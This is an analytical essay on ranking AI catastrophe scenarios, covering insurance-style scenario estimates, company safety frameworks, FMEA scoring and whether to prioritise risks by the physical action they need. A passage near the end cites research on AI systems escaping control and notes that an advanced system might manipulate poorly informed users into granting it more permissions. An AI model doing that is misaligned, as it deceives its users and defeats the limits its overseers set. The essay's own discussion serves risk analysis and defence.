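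Insurers face this problem when they cover rare disasters, so they also study imagined ones. In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's of London and researchers at Cambridge published *Business Blackout*, a scenario in which a cyberattack leaves 93 million Americans without electricity. They estimated it would cost the American economy $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. In 2023 Lloyd's estimated that a major attack on a payments system could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, which is 35 times the expert study's threshold.

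These scenarios show that a digital event could be large enough, but they are far larger than anything that has happened. In a July 2026 report listed in GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, Matthew van der Merwe writes that a catastrophic attack on the American grid would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week. Van der Merwe estimates that this would be four orders of magnitude more disruptive than any recorded cyberattack on a grid. The 2015 attack in Ukraine affected about 225,000 customers for up to six hours, or at most 1.35 million customer-hours. A week without power for 100 million people is 16.8 billion person-hours, about 12,000 times as much, which is consistent with that estimate.

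Carpenter and colleagues argue that relying only on past events leads people to treat the worst thing that has happened as the worst that can happen. They call this the Lucretius problem. American insurers already have to estimate what they would lose in terrorist attacks that have never occurred, including a radioactive bomb in Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar routine for AI, in which one group writes detailed scenarios and an independent group of underwriters estimates how likely and how costly each would be.

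Keeping the groups separate matters because a vivid story can seem more probable than it is. Carpenter and colleagues think the routine could also calm exaggerated fears, since it may show that a detailed scenario needs several unlikely steps. But underwriters would still have little data on which to base their judgments. If the true digital rate at $100 billion could be ten times higher or lower than the invented 0.002, the digital share could range from 7% to 89%.

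### Rates that change

The formula also assumes that AI will be no more dangerous in ten years than it is today. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert thought that rapid AI progress would raise the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2050 from 1% to 5%. The rates for different pathways are also unlikely to rise together.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that digital catastrophes happen at a rate of 0.02 a year and biological ones at 0.005. The formula gives a digital catastrophe an 80% chance of coming first. But if automated laboratories raise the biological rate to 0.08 after five years, the true chance is 27%. There is an 88% chance that neither kind happens in the first five years, and after that a biological catastrophe is four times as likely as a digital one to come first.

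At a lower threshold, where every rate might be ten times as high, the same rise in the biological rate matters much less. There would be a 71% chance of a catastrophe before the rise, and a digital catastrophe would still have a 63% chance of coming first overall. Today's evidence is therefore a better guide to the first billion-dollar disaster than to the first disaster that kills a million people, because the deadlier one will probably depend on technology and defences that do not exist yet.

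### Events that affect one another

Independence is another doubtful assumption. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* warns that one catastrophe could make others worse. A cyberattack on hospitals during an epidemic would be an example. Suppose that such mixed events cause losses of more than $100 billion at a hypothetical rate of 0.001 a year, in addition to the rates in the earlier example. The first catastrophe would then be purely digital in 36% of cases, purely biological in 45% and mixed in 18%. If there were only two categories, whichever one included the mixed cases would be more likely to come first.

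Small disasters can also affect how likely larger ones are. Some forecasters in the 2026 survey expected that warning events would lead governments to adopt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Bales describes the opposite possibility, in which each harm leaves society less able to deal with the next. A digital disaster that cost $1 billion might make a much larger biological one more or less likely, depending on how people responded.

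Finally, the formula counts single events, but much digital harm accumulates. Kamile Lukosiute, John Halstead and Luca Righetti argue in *Global Cybercrime Damages* (2026) that AI companies' safety frameworks usually focus on individual attacks that cause large-scale harm, although cybercrime causes its damage through many separate incidents. Losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI reached nearly $21 billion in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert in the 2026 survey expects $70 billion in 2031, and the experts gave a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more. Losses from a year of ordinary fraud could then approach the experts' $100 billion threshold without any single event that a forecaster could call the first catastrophe.

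## Should threat models rank scenarios by the physical action they need?

Forecasts leave the order of the pathways uncertain, but companies and governments still have to decide which scenarios to prepare for first. One option is to rank scenarios by the physical action they need. This would take less guesswork than a forecast, because an analyst can often list what an attacker would have to make, buy or move even without knowing how likely the attack is. None of the published schemes below ranks scenarios mainly this way, though some consider physical obstacles for narrower purposes.

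### How existing schemes sort scenarios

AI companies mostly sort scenarios by what a model can do and what harm could follow. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview of twelve companies' policies, begins with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model could pose severe risks and would need new protections.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a danger gets the closest tracking only if it meets five criteria. AI must plausibly be able to cause the harm, the relevant ability must be measurable, and the harm must be one that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also have been impossible with the tools of about 2021, and be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself met these criteria. Persuasion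 did not, and OpenAI argued that many of its dangers need society-wide solutions.

The last test resembles speed of damage and recoverability. None of the five is about physical action, but physical obstacles were part of the reason OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list for further research. A bomb-maker would need fissile material and specialized equipment. Another reason was that nobody can fully study the threat without classified information. Physical action also helps define the top level of OpenAI's biological scale, which a model can reach by running equipment that makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help.

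OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European rules. The framework keeps that top level but sets a much lower threshold for harm, at 50 deaths or $1 billion. It also adds manipulation as an exploratory category, which has no levels yet.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends the same protection against theft for models that could greatly help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or manipulation, but for different reasons. Google considers some of these weapons hard to defend against, expects automated defences to help against cyberattacks, and thinks harm from manipulation would develop more slowly. It recommends the strongest protection for a model that could fully automate AI research, which is done almost entirely on computers.

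Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical or biological weapons. For novel weapons, Anthropic names scarce human expertise as the main barrier and asks whether a model could substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Ranking scenarios only by their physical steps would leave out that barrier.

Chin describes each risk along seven dimensions:

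- intent: misuse or accident
- competency: whether the model succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful
- entity: humans, AI or both
- polarity: one agent or several
- linearity: a simple chain of causes or one with feedback
- reach: whether the harm spills over to outsiders
- order: direct or knock-on effects

Chin's scheme does not include physical action among the attributes it uses to describe risks. It describes weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks identically except under "entity", because AI might carry out a cyberattack without people. Chin observes that a cyberattack can stay entirely digital, yet lists autonomous weapons as a similar risk. The scheme is meant to help choose protections, not rank risks. For example, Chin pairs misuse with identity checks on customers, and accidents with analysis of what failed.

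Economic loss does produce a ranking. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organization Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. They found 40, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate a cost. The estimates ran from $30 billion to $550 trillion, with human extinction at the top. They converted each one into a score:

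score = 100 × log₁₀(loss in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴).

Stix and colleagues plotted severity against persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), but used the same cost estimate for both, so their graph cannot show a disaster that is severe but easy to stop. A $30 billion loss scores 71 and a $550 trillion loss scores 100, although the second is about 18,000 times as large.

They also describe a 2011 American government assessment that did distinguish attacks on physical targets from attacks on data. A cyberattack on physical infrastructure counted as a national-level event if it cost more than $100 million, while an attack on data had to cost at least $1 billion. But the threshold depended on what the attack damaged, not on what the attacker had to do.

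Like all these schemes, a ranking by physical action could cover only the scenarios somebody has described. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve companies' policies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored close to zero on plans to look for unknown risks. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi similarly objects that OpenAI's policy applies only to specific dangers that the company can name and measure.

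### Does more physical action mean slower, more visible or deadlier harm?

Ranking scenarios by physical action would be a useful shortcut if physical action correlated with the qualities people care about. The table lists the five pathways roughly from least to most physical, with their usual levels on the actuation scale.

| Pathway | Bottleneck | Speed of damage | Detectability | Recoverability |
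|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informational (level 1, or 3 if it kills) | Attention and belief | Usually slow; minutes for a false alarm | Content easy to find, effects hard to prove | Partial, through corrections |
| Financial (level 1) | A weakness that already exists, such as heavy debt | Seconds to days | Obvious once it starts, cause disputed | Good if records survive and the assets are sound |
| Cyber (levels 1–2) | Damage both widespread and lasting | Hours to spread, days to years to repair | Outages obvious, quiet theft hidden | Good with backups, none for stolen secrets |
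| Biological (level 4) | Laboratory skill and access | Faster than the response if contagious | Chances to notice before release, origin hard to prove | None for deaths |
| Robotic (level 2 for hijacked machines, 5 for weapons) | A shared fault, or authority to fire and reliable targeting | Minutes to hours | Visible at once, responsibility unclear | Machines replaceable, deaths permanent |

The need for physical action slows an attacker's preparations but has much less effect on how quickly the attack does damage once it begins. A contagious disease can spread faster than people can contain it, and drones that are already in position can strike within minutes. False information needs the least physical action but usually works slowly, as Google assumes in its treatment of manipulation. Only the financial pathway and the faster cyberattacks fit the idea that attacks requiring less physical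 action do damage sooner.

The answer also depends on when the timing starts. Chin points out that the 2010 flash crash took minutes, but the move to automated trading that made it possible had taken years.

Early detection fits the expected pattern better, because a biological attacker's purchases may attract attention, although a government that already owns armed drones doesn't need to buy anything. Once damage begins, the order of detection is almost the reverse of the expected one, because traders see a market fall within seconds while doctors may need weeks to recognize an outbreak.

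Network intrusions can stay hidden for far longer. In February 2024, US agencies reported that a Chinese state-backed group known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some critical infrastructure networks for at least five years. An intruder who can control a pump or a power switch ranks one level higher on the scale than a thief who empties an account, but may be much harder to notice. Years can also pass between the break-in and any damage, so digital harm is not always fast.

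More severe scenarios need more physical action only if severity is measured in deaths. Of the five pathways, the biological one leads most directly to a million deaths. Digital scenarios can be just as severe in financial terms. Lloyd's, for example, estimates that an attack on payments could cost $3.5 trillion. A false missile warning is an exception even when severity is measured in deaths, because it could start a war even if the sender had no weapons.

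The table has only two pathways at its physical end, so any pattern rests on very few cases. If the pattern for deaths is real, the attacks that are hardest to carry out tend to kill the most people, which is a reason not to put the least physical scenarios first.

### Scoring severity, occurrence and detection

Engineers also have to compare very different dangers, such as a part that often sticks and a part that almost never breaks but kills someone when it does. Many use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which grew out of an American military procedure of 1949. A team lists the parts of a product or the steps of a process, works out how each could fail, and traces the consequences. It then scores every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and difficulty of detection. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and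 the team usually deals with the failures with the highest numbers first.

For threat models, the method has the advantage of keeping three questions apart that a ranking by physical action would merge: how bad the harm is, how likely it is, and how easily people would notice it. Multiplying the scores, however, can hide large differences:

9 × 2 × 8 = 144

6 × 6 × 4 = 144

The top line could describe an engineered epidemic that is extremely severe, rare and hard to spot in advance. The bottom line could describe a campaign of AI-assisted break-ins that is moderately severe, fairly common and easier to notice. A team that ranked scenarios by their totals would treat the two as equally urgent.

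The reason is that the scores are ranks, not amounts. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose a severity of 6 means 1,000 deaths and a 9 means a million, while an occurrence of 6 means once in ten years and a 2 means once in 1,000 years. The epidemic then kills an average of 1,000 people a year and the break-ins kill 100. Yet severity times occurrence is 18 for the epidemic and 36 for the break-ins. Their overall scores are equal only because the epidemic is harder to detect.

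In 2019 the American and German car industries published a joint handbook that replaced the multiplication with a table of priorities, in which severity carries the most weight. With a similar table for AI, a scenario that could kill a million people would be less likely to rank low just because its occurrence score was low, though somebody would still have to estimate how likely each scenario is.

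Adding physical action as a fourth score would make the problem worse, because the need for laboratory work is already one reason for the epidemic's low occurrence score. If the team also scored ease of physical action, with 3 for the epidemic and 9 for the break-ins, the totals would become 432 and 1,296. The team would have counted the same obstacle twice, and the epidemic would score a third as high as the break-ins despite being deadlier.

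### Actuation as the main ranking

An advantage of ranking scenarios mainly by physical action is that other people can check the ranking. Two analysts' estimates of the chance of an unprecedented attack might differ by a factor of 100, but they could still agree that it needs a laboratory and that a hoax needs only an internet connection. The ranking would also draw attention to attacks that many people could attempt today. If the severity threshold is low enough that frequent digital events make up most catastrophes, the ranking may also put the pathways in the right order.

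The main danger of this ranking is that it would draw attention away from rare but deadlier scenarios. If a government team listed 50 scenarios, started with those that need the least physical action, and had time to study ten, it would probably study only scams, hoaxes and break-ins and never reach an engineered epidemic. The formula for which pathway comes first would not correct this, because it concerns order and not the size of the loss. If an epidemic were a tenth as likely as a cyberattack but killed 10,000 times as many people, its expected death toll would be 1,000 times as high.

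OpenAI's decision on nuclear weapons shows that physical barriers can lead a company to rank a danger lower. OpenAI limited the effect by continuing to research nuclear risks, and by giving them priority because it expected them to be substantially more severe. A team that ranked scenarios only by how little physical action they need would have no such reason to reconsider the ones at the bottom. If it put the most physical scenarios first instead, it might neglect digital disasters that could happen sooner. The amount of physical action needed is easy to check, but that doesn't make up for either problem, so it is a poor choice for the main ranking.

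### Actuation as one input to likelihood

The physical action a scenario needs is more useful as one part of an estimate of its likelihood, as in the limiting-step argument, than as the basis for ranking. The analyst can then account for severity separately.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone attempts a certain biological attack once in 100 years on average, that 5% of attempts succeed, and that a success kills two million people. The expected toll is

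0.01 × 0.05 × 2,000,000 = 1,000 deaths a year.

If automated laboratories raise the success rate to 25%, the expected toll rises to 5,000. The attack still involves the same amount of physical work, so its rank by physical action would not change. The same would be true if an AI system hired people to do the work.

Carpenter and colleagues offer a way to produce such estimates, using separate scenario writers and underwriters. They divide disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet. Writing scenarios moves some disasters out of the last group, which helps with the gap that Stelling and colleagues found. Carpenter and colleagues want the scenarios to describe in detail the causes and what could reduce the harm. A scenario that specifies who would have to obtain what, and who might stop them, gives an underwriter something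 definite to judge.

Nobody knows how likely the physical step is to succeed. In Active Site's laboratory trial, the median forecast for novices with AI was about five times their actual success rate. An error that large in the example above could mean a true toll of 200 deaths a year instead of 1,000, which might reverse the order of two scenarios. Analysts could also misidentify the main obstacle, for instance by focusing on equipment when expertise is scarcer.

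Analysts can partly address this problem by publishing a range of estimates and showing whether the ranking changes within it. Companies would also have to say how much risk is too much. Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25% on defining that limit, so even a good estimate would often have no limit to be compared with.

### Actuation as a guide to where defences can go

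Identifying the physical steps in an attack also helps analysts see where people outside an AI company could stop it, as supporters of downstream defences argue. An analyst can see that a supplier could check an order, or that a machine's owner could fit a manual control, without knowing how likely the attack is. Chin's diagrams of risk pathways serve this purpose. For a biological attack, they allow for early measures, such as limiting what a design tool can do, and later ones that would make a pandemic less likely or less severe.

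Stix and colleagues apply a similar idea to AI systems that might escape control. They distinguish a system's affordances, which are its means of affecting the world, from its permissions, which are what it is allowed to do with them. For each affordance, they would ask whether the task requires it and what harm it could enable, and then grant the fewest permissions the task needs. At a waterworks, for example, an AI system that forecasts demand may need to read the sensors but does not need to control the pumps. If its job includes the pumps, the owner can require a person to approve large changes. These limits help against accidents as well as attacks.

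However, a list of places for defences does not show which ones to fund first. Ten checks on a very unlikely attack may save fewer lives than one check on a likely attack. People may also overlook scenarios that offer few physical places to intervene, even when those scenarios need the most work in advance. OpenAI thinks the best protection against manipulation may be to monitor how people use a model after its release, which would not appear on a list of physical steps. Limits on an AI system also last only as long as people keep to them, and Stix and colleagues warn that an advanced system might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more affordances and permissions.

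Listing the physical actions a scenario needs is therefore most useful for choosing defences, after another method has chosen the scenarios. A team might pick an engineered epidemic and a flaw in widely used software because both have high expected losses. For the epidemic, the team could use the list to identify DNA sellers and owners of automated laboratories as places for defences. For the software flaw, the list would be nearly empty, so the team would know to spend its money on finding the flaw before an attacker does and repairing it.
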